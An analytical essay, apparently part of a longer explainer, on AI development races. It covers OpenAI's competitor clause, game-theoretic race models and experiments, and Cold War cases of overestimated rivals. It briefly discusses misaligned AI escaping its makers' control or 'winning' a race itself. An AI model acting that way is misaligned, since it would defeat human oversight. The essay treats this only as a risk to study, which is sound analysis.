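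OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release could raise the level of risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This is fairly persuasive for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever capable system has the weakest safeguards, so strict safeguards elsewhere may do little to stop him. The argument is much less persuasive for accidents in which an AI system gets out of control. A rival's poorly controlled system doesn't make OpenAI's safer, and two such systems are more dangerous than one. The clause applies to every capability area that OpenAI tracks, although the framework elsewhere distinguishes between malicious users and misaligned models.

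Even for misuse, the clause could let safeguards decline in steps. Suppose that on some scale OpenAI's safeguards score 80 and a rival releases a similar system that scores 40. OpenAI could drop to 45 and still be more protective. If the rival then fell to 30, OpenAI could drop again. It would always have to be more protective than the least careful company, but the difference could become small. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but like the bandits with their beans, OpenAI might judge each step too small to be a meaningful increase in risk.

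Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) object to the framework as a whole in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Rodriguez (2026), on the 80,000 Hours podcast, sums up the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well". This summary conveys the competitive pressure but leaves out the conditions, which at least oblige OpenAI to say publicly that it is lowering its requirements.

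OpenAI has also held back at times without waiting for all its competitors to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has paused internal training and kept back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power it needed. A company can accept such delays and extra computing if its competitors are slow to take advantage. Rodriguez expects that to become less likely as AI systems take over more of the research, because a company that stops for a month could then fall several months behind.

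## What makes a competition a race, and what racing does to safety

A technology race is a competition in which being first, or ahead, is worth enough that each side gives up safety or other goods for speed. If pausing for a month would put a company several months behind, it has a reason to keep going. The strength of that reason depends on how much the company would lose by coming second, which in many industries is not very much.

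Some definitions of a race include the judgment that racing is bad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an AI race as competitive pressure to deploy AI unsafely, although this is in nobody's interest. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes teams whose incentives lead them to take risks that society would consider irresponsible. Both descriptions may well fit AI, but a definition should leave open whether racing is a mistake, because the competitor argument claims that it sometimes isn't.

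People also use the word "race" for other kinds of competition. In an arms build-up, each side makes more of a weapon it already knows how to make. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the main dangers of a build-up are war and wasted money, whereas in a technology race the work itself can cause a disaster, and each side can reduce that risk by slowing down. In a market contest, companies compete for customers, and the second-best company can still make a good profit. A general rivalry between two states need not involve any particular technology. Any of these can become a race if enough depends on finishing first, as when two drug companies seek the same patent.

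### Is there a finish line?

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that getting a technology first usually doesn't change the balance of power. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power stayed the same, and every developed country now has electricity. He thinks the same is true of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, with no slightly worse version available. Stealth bombers are a more typical case. When the United States built them, its rivals were left with planes that were somewhat worse and somewhat easier to detect. Alexander expects AI to be like the stealth bomber, so a country two years behind would still have AI, but a worse version.

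He makes an exception for AI that improves itself so fast that a six-month lead would be enough to get fusion power and starships first. In that case there really would be a race to win. But he thinks nobody could check whether such an AI still did what its makers wanted, since it would rewrite itself many times in a night. He complains that some people contradict themselves by saying both that AI is too ordinary a technology for alignment to matter and that a delay for alignment would be unacceptable because we must win the race.

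This is a fair objection to anyone who makes both claims, but there are positions in between. AI might decide a war without an explosion in its abilities, and Alexander himself concedes that it could change the outcome of a badly timed war.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that competition over AI has no finish line like the Moon landing. In their view, a military lead in AI would be temporary unless the leading country used it to conquer or cripple its rival. They also think the leader's progress helps the followers. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked. But the release showed that the approach succeeded, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads, such as those in stealth aircraft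 and in the machines that print advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

The best reply to them is that self-improving AI could make a small lead decisive, as supporters of racing to AGI argue. Suppose that one country is always six months behind another. If AI doubles in ability every six months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as the follower's. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, they are 64 times as capable. The same six-month lead then gives the leader a much larger advantage to use against the follower before it catches up.

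Arbel and Tokson answer that research usually brings diminishing returns, that chips and electricity would limit the pace, and that a rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. The last point is weaker, because a leader that could disarm its rival within six months would not need a lasting advantage, though nobody knows whether a leader could do this. Rendall and colleagues think AI's growing role in writing the software for AI research may already be an early stage of self-improvement, but they also report the sceptics' point that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

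In a 2023 article for Time, Katja Grace gives another reason to doubt that AI is an ordinary arms race: the winner may be the AI itself. She imagines a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person thinks that if he sprints, the ice may break and everyone will fall in, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully than he would. Whether this is a good reason to sprint depends on how much safer walking would be, how bad it would be to arrive second, and what Bob will do when he sees someone start to run.

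### Two payoff tables

Game theorists use simple tables to show how such considerations combine. Each cell in the tables below gives our score first and the rival's second, and higher scores are better.

A prisoner's dilemma:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, we score 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, we score 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gives us the higher score whatever the rival does, and the rival can reason the same way. So both sides race and score 1, although both would have scored 3 if neither had raced.

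Now suppose that each side would rather share a safe technology than win a dangerous race. Racing alone is then worth 3, and holding back together is worth 4. This is an assurance game:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| We race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Our best choice now depends on how likely we think the rival is to hold back. If that probability is p, holding back gives us 4p on average, and racing gives us 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one half, and racing is better when p is below it. At 70 per cent, holding back gives 2.8 and racing 2.4, while at 40 per cent holding back gives 1.6 and racing 1.8.

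The competitor argument assumes that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the rival. One of its five premises is that the rival would build the technology whatever we do, as a rival with the scores in the first table would. In an assurance game, the rival builds only if it thinks we are likely to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing to AGI and find the prisoner's dilemma at its centre. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) proposes that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

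The competitor argument's conclusion can still hold in an assurance game if the rival will probably race. But it would be odd to stop there, since both sides would gain if we could change the rival's expectations. The two sides may also score the outcomes differently. If the rival's scores are those of a prisoner's dilemma, it will race even if we would rather not, and we do better to race as well.

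Even a prisoner's dilemma has ways out. If racing brought a penalty of more than one point, each side would do better to hold back whatever the other did. Repetition can also help. Suppose the two sides play repeatedly, and each threatens to race for ever once the other has raced. A side that races gets 4 points once and then 1 in every later round, while a side that keeps holding back gets 3 each time. With these scores, the threat is enough to deter racing if there is at least a one in three chance that each round will be followed by another. But the threat works less well the more decisive the technology is, because a truly decisive one may be won only once, and the loser may never get the chance to retaliate.

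### The security dilemma

Two states in an assurance game can race out of fear, even though neither wants to. In a security dilemma, a step that one state takes to protect itself looks like a threat to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less secure.

Suppose two states each hold back because each is 60 per cent confident that the other will. One of them then builds a large computing centre to defend its banks and power stations against hackers. The second state cannot tell what the centre is for, and its confidence falls to 45 per cent. With the scores above, it now does better to race. When it starts, the first state sees its rival racing, as it had feared, and races too.

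Rendall and colleagues think AI is especially likely to cause such misunderstandings. Governments can count planes and missiles, but AI's abilities are hard to measure, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Fear of a sudden, decisive lead also makes waiting for better evidence seem more dangerous. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can help create one, because each country's leaders treat the other's investment as proof that the race is real.

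Reassurance can resolve a security dilemma, since a frightened state that learns its rival is holding back will want to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma it would be useless or worse, because the rival would use it to get ahead. Frightened and ambitious rivals can be hard to tell apart, since both may buy the same chips and give the same speeches. Governments have sometimes guessed wrong and raced against a rival that was barely competing.

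### Racing to the precipice

In the payoff tables, racing is all or nothing, but a real developer can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how careful competing AI teams would choose to be, and many later models start from it.

The model gives each of n teams a random capability, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

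A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much the teams differ in ability. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners on safety, but when µ is small, a little recklessness can decide the race.

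Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. In the first case, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also loses ε/n, because it would have won one time in n anyway and its AI is now more likely to fail. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

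If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5, each chooses a safety level of 1.5/2, or 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster. A team that lowered its safety level by 0.01 would win about 0.67 percentage points more often, a gain worth 0.005. It would lose the same amount through extra failures, so neither team has a reason to change.

Neither team has gained anything by taking this risk, because each still wins half the time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a formula for a team's expected payoff, which here comes to half of 0.75, or 0.375. If both had been completely safe, each team's expected payoff would have been 0.5.

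If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If µ is less than en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the top two teams. This level is just low enough that the second team gains nothing by reducing its own safety to overtake the leader. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is less than e. When µ is larger, the chance is higher by (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

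With µ at 1.5, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity makes it safer. But when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, adding teams reduces the danger. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

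Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to take risks. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the enmity between them, as the table shows.

The directions of these effects matter much more than the exact percentages. The model assumes that all teams hate each other equally, that adding a unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit, and that the team with the best score always wins. Teams also choose only once, so they can't wait, learn or respond to a rival's restraint.

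### Luck and knowledge of the rival

Research involves luck, so a team that is slightly behind sometimes finishes first. Emery-Xu and colleagues change the model to allow for this in a contest between two states. The state with the higher score is more likely to win, and a number they call decisiveness determines how much more likely. If one state's score is half a point higher than the other's, it wins about 62 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and about 95 per cent of the time when it is 6.

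They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a state has little reason to cut corners if luck will probably decide the winner. When states learn about each other, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. In the main example, states are safer knowing about each other than knowing only about themselves until decisiveness reaches about 6. Above that, the danger from close races outweighs the safety gained when states are far apart. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the extreme case of decisiveness, in which the best score always wins, and their result for bitter rivals still holds there.

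Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's work is dangerous too, both states take less care, because some of what each state spends on safety protects its rival's success, which it values less than its own.

The teams and states in these models choose their level of safety only once, so information cannot help anyone to keep a bargain. The models therefore don't show that governments should keep their progress secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. In one pattern of behaviour, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the safe level and then pauses until either safety research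 or its rival catches up. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause unless they are already far above the safe level. A firm can follow this pattern only if it knows how advanced the other is. According to Gan's summary of Fudenberg and Koh's work on such a contest, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace.

So information can make recklessness more tempting in a one-time race, but it can also make lasting restraint possible. Whether openness would help in a particular competition depends on whether it is more like a one-time race or a contest in which rivals can sustain restraint.

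### Laggards who can wait

The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also lets the competitors wait. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period a state may wait, use a cautious version, or use the most powerful version it can build. A state that uses the powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that learns enough can eventually use the technology without any danger. Both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

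Armstrong and colleagues found that when capabilities are public, the leader is least careful if a rival is close behind. Stafford and colleagues, however, found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. They compare states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level can hope to win fairly, and those far behind give up, but one who is only somewhat behind may see cheating as his best chance. Similarly, if enmity is high and the lagging state's technology is good enough to win, that state uses it before it is safe. If it caught up, it would know more and could get the same performance with less risk. When enmity is moderate or the lagging state is weak, it waits, and the danger rises as it catches up.

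The two models reach different conclusions because Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as fixed, so a team can improve its position only by being less careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state can improve its position by waiting to learn more, so laggards are most dangerous when they don't expect to have time to do this.

They also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one example, if the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states leave the technology alone while one is behind. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, only the laggard does. Below 17 per cent, both always use the most powerful version. Lowering the danger from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore lead two states that had held back to use it. This complicates the proposal by Rendall and colleagues that the United States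 share alignment methods with China. A large enough improvement still helps, and even a small one benefits bitter enemies who already use the dangerous version.

Enmity itself never makes the race safer in this model. The model can have more than one equilibrium, and Stafford and colleagues mostly report the one with the least risk. They note that in a middle range of incentives the race is another assurance game, in which each state avoids the riskier choices only if it expects the other to avoid them too.

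In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader can also offer to share some of its knowledge if the laggard gives up one dangerous technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

### Who suffers if something goes wrong

A developer's willingness to take risks also depends on whether it would be harmed itself. In one case from the Second World War, the harm fell on the side that was hurrying. As the US military moved quickly from biplanes to jets, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people, according to figures that Stafford and colleagues take from Danzig.

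*To regulate or not* (2019), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors, models companies that need many rounds of work to reach their goal. A safe company pays for precautions and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one saves the money and moves faster, but it may suffer a setback, which becomes more likely each time it ignores safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same model and divides the profits in each round in proportion to speed, so a company one and a half times as fast as its only competitor gets 60 per cent. Customers may also discover that a company is unsafe and refuse its product.

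The model is evolutionary: companies copy the strategies that have earned the most. Han and his co-authors found that companies that ignore safety tend to win when the goal is close, which leaves society worse off. But they also found conditions in which more risk-taking would be better for everyone, because setbacks are unlikely and the technology arrives sooner. Regulating every race the same way would therefore do harm in some of them.

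*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of a disaster does not deter anyone from going first if the disaster would strike everybody. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that deploying an AI system first is worth 10, that a disaster is worth −1,000 to every developer, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of one whoever goes first. The expected loss from disaster is 200 either way, so going first is worth −190 and letting the rival go first is worth −200. Going first would still be better by 10 if the disaster were a hundred times worse, because the disaster counts equally against both choices.

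This argument depends on the risk being the same whoever goes first. If letting the rival go first reduced the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to less than 19, waiting would be better. If the disaster were a hundred times worse, any reduction of more than a hundredth of a percentage point would justify waiting. So the size of the disaster matters a great deal to a developer whose restraint makes the world even slightly safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, firms may race for ever when the risk is low but cannot do so when it is high.

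In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a model to estimate how much faster AI companies go when they compete than they would under a common rule. It covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power each may use to improve its systems, set at the level best for the three together, would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

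Each company goes too fast because it wants to beat the others to a commercial prize and because it counts only its own share of the losses its speed may cause. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes most of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. Stricter precautions alone do less than slowing down. If all three companies raised the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 per cent.

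Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of the contest to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent, the contest would account for 44 per cent of the gap. The benefit of delay also depends on how quickly safety research progresses in the extra time, which nobody has measured.

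Several of Gan's results do not depend on the exact numbers. When one company slows down alone, its competitors also slow down, but by less, so this achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. Each company races harder when there are more companies, provided that their number does not change the danger at a given pace. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

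Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, since in their model a team learns how far ahead its rival is but can't copy it, which gives the team a reason to cut corners. In Gan's model, a team gets its rival's technology and no longer has anyone to catch. Real companies publish late and withhold a lot, so they would get only part of this benefit, and competitors abroad could use whatever they published.

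### How people play

All these models assume that developers calculate, or that they copy others who have done well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They put 338 participants in pairs, and in each round every player chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

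The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that players facing 90 per cent would be more careful than those facing 60, but they found no significant difference, and many players took the unsafe option even at 90 per cent. A separate test of the players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

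The other player's previous choice was a better guide. In the fullest analyses, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would be unsafe in the next round. Players who began unsafely also tended to stay unsafe. The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but the evidence that this matters is weaker. Being ahead made players more careful if both had chosen safely in the previous round, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them.

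Players responded to their opponents' choices, which is evidence against the idea that each side has fixed intentions. It also gives some support to conditional restraint, since people may follow a safe example as well as a dangerous one. But an unsafe player risked only his own winnings, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people would act if a mistake could harm everyone, including the opponent.

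*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as the players. According to its full title, the models follow more extreme policies than people do, which is a reason not to use them as substitutes for human players.

In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and leading AI companies, choose what research and policies to pursue, and negotiate with each other while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years. It reports that races made the simulated world less stable and that international cooperation was crucial in avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises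 could change the course of a game.

These findings cannot show how likely a real race is to end badly. The designers decide how dangerous the technology is and the facilitators decide what each move leads to, so a catastrophe in the game partly reflects what they already believe. The players have no voters or shareholders to answer to, and many come because they are interested in the dangers of AI. The games are more useful for finding moves that a simple model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's system instead of developing one faster.

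## Races against rivals who were not running

Two states can race out of fear alone, so a race can begin with a mistaken belief about what the rival is doing. People who make the competitor argument need to know what the rival is doing, but they usually have very little information about it. For some past claims, archives and captured papers now show what the rival was doing. The best documented cases are the fear of a German atomic bomb and the American "bomber gap" and then "missile gap" of the 1950s.

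### The German bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised that this might make a bomb possible. In August 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The letter cited two signs of German interest. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official named Weizsäcker worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

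Szilard and Einstein were right that Germany was interested, since it started a uranium project that year. But by 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the project's physicists expected a bomb to take another three or four years, too long to affect the war. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) says that Hitler decided against an all-out effort that June, and that German industry also needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons. A few small groups kept working, mainly on a reactor. The United States was then starting the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of its national income in 1944.

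By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on an atomic bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted stronger proof. The Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, found it in Strasbourg in November 1944, in the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The next spring the team reached the last German reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had done in December 1942. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, their leader, Werner Heisenberg, at first refused to believe the news.

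The discovery did not stop the Manhattan Project. The United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered and dropped two more on Japan three weeks later.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project because of the threat of a German bomb. In a 1985 essay that Miller (2005) quotes in *leaving manhatten project*, he recalled persuading himself that the only way to stop the Germans from using a bomb was to have one and threaten to retaliate. He never expected the Allies to use theirs. At Los Alamos he saw how enormous the American effort was and began to doubt that Germany could match it. But he stayed, according to a recollection in *Joseph Rotblat*, because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut.

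Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren calls him in *Retrospective* the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

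Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, and Rotblat tried to find out why they stayed. Most often they told him they wanted to see whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos made Rotblat keep his own reasons secret, so officially he was going home because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

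The *Bulletin* article says the scientists "were surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. It adds that better intelligence might have reduced the need for the project. The second claim is less certain, because Hitler could have reversed any decision that spies accurately reported, and even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was frightening enough to matter.

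The competitor argument is harder to use in defence of carrying on after 1944, because the competitor had dropped out. By then the project had other purposes, and thousands of people were working on something that was nearly finished. A government that starts a programme because of a rival may therefore continue it for other reasons, unless it has decided in advance what evidence would make it stop.

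### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air display in 1955, Soviet crews apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand repeatedly, in different formations. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, observers thought they had seen at least 20, which by the usual rules of thumb implied a fleet of up to 40. In 1954, American analysts had projected that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. After the display, they suspected a crash programme. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) reports that they forecast nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960.

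A joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies from August 1960, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, put the number of Soviet heavy bombers that summer at 135, including tankers. The forecast from before the air display had been much closer to that figure.

The Strategy Bridge blames mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival will want what we would want in its place. The United States relied on long-range bombers, so analysts expected the Soviet Union to build a large fleet of them too, although the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing. In an estimate of March 1956, reprinted in the CIA history, analysts reasoned that the Soviets would have to rely mainly on aircraft. They also warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, which they had done by the late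 1950s.

Photographs from the U-2 spy plane, which first flew over the Soviet Union in 1956, helped bring estimates of Soviet bomber numbers close to reality by 1958. Policy changed only partly. Congress had already voted the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. He turned down some later requests for more bombers, but he could not show the public his evidence without revealing the U-2.

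### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch the first satellite, Sputnik. Many American experts feared that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, shared this fear as a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

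In their joint estimate of August 1960, the agencies admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch site besides the test range. They based their forecasts partly on indirect evidence, such as what Soviet planners would probably want and how Soviet factories usually worked. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records how many missiles each agency had expected the Soviets to have ready by mid-1961. The table compares these forecasts, and the agencies' forecasts of launchers for mid-1963, with the joint estimate of September 1961.

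| | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The September figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The agencies had lowered their estimate sharply after new intelligence, including satellite photographs, showed what Soviet missile sites looked like and that many suspected sites were empty. The Air Force still dissented, putting the current number at about 50.

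Ellsberg gave a lower figure than any of these in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), which the *Bulletin* article quotes. He recalled an estimate of "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate is less exact, but its low end allows for only a few launchers, at the test range and perhaps at Plesetsk, which is also fewer than the United States had.

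Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets could not have been bent on world conquest, since they had passed up their one chance at a disarming first strike. The September estimate gives a less reassuring explanation. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently chose to build only a few and quickly develop a better one. The agencies still believed that the Soviets wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. The Soviet Union was already building missiles quickly, but few could reach the United States, and some 250 to 300 medium-range launchers were aimed mainly at Europe.

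Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, say that the alarm of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. They say the new estimate gave the government a sounder basis for deciding what to buy in 1962 and 1963. The estimate may also have helped to hold down the number of missiles. Gresham, in a popular history, mentions a Strategic Air Command figure of 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times what the United States eventually built. Even so, the country went from about 40 ICBMs in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1967. President Johnson said that year that satellites had shown the earlier guesses to be far off, and that the country had been building things it did not need.

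### Belfield's argument

In 2022, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, considered the German and missile cases together. He argued that in both, able and well-meaning experts believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy and helped start a sprint, a crash programme to get a weapon first. But the enemy had decided not to sprint, so the main effect was to bring a dangerous weapon into the world sooner. Belfield argued that today's experts are no cleverer than Einstein or the analysts at RAND, and should make sure a rival is really racing before they call for a sprint.

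The *Bulletin* article, a short version of this argument, acknowledges that not all sprints are mistaken and that not all mistaken ones are dangerous. It recommends gathering as much intelligence as possible about rivals and assessing it soberly. Like Rendall and colleagues, it says misjudgements are especially likely with AI, partly because a country can fake progress fairly easily.

The claim that rushing to beat an overestimated rival makes a weapon arrive sooner is strong for the atomic bomb. It is hard to imagine the United States spending so much on an unproven weapon in peacetime, and without the American project the Soviets would have had no design to steal. The claim is weaker for missiles, because the United States had made the ICBM a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and the Soviets were the first to fly one. Fear of a missile gap probably affected how many missiles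 the United States built, and how hurriedly, more than it affected when ICBMs first appeared.

### Wohlstetter's count

Some rivals were running, including the Soviet Union, which built both atomic and hydrogen bombs. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence expected it. Three weeks after the test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

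The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought such underestimates were common. By the early 1970s, many critics of American defence policy believed that the Pentagon always exaggerated Soviet forces and then built up its own to match. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested this claim against 51 predictions defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971 about Soviet missiles and bombers. He left out short-term predictions, which mostly covered launchers already under construction.

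Each prediction gave a range. The middle of the range was too high in only 2 of the 51 cases, and even the top was too high in only 9. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged two thirds of the eventual number. The errors look worse if one leaves out the missiles the Americans already knew about. The actual increase in ICBMs was on average three times the middle forecast.

Wohlstetter explained this partly as an overreaction to the embarrassment of the missile gap. He also blamed mirror-imaging. Many American strategists thought a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter anyone, and assumed the Soviets agreed. In April 1965, when the Soviets had about 200 ICBMs, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, saw no sign that they wanted a force as large as America's. Between October 1966 and October 1967 the Soviet total rose from 340 to 720, and it passed the American total a few years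 later. President Johnson made his remark about needless fears during this increase.

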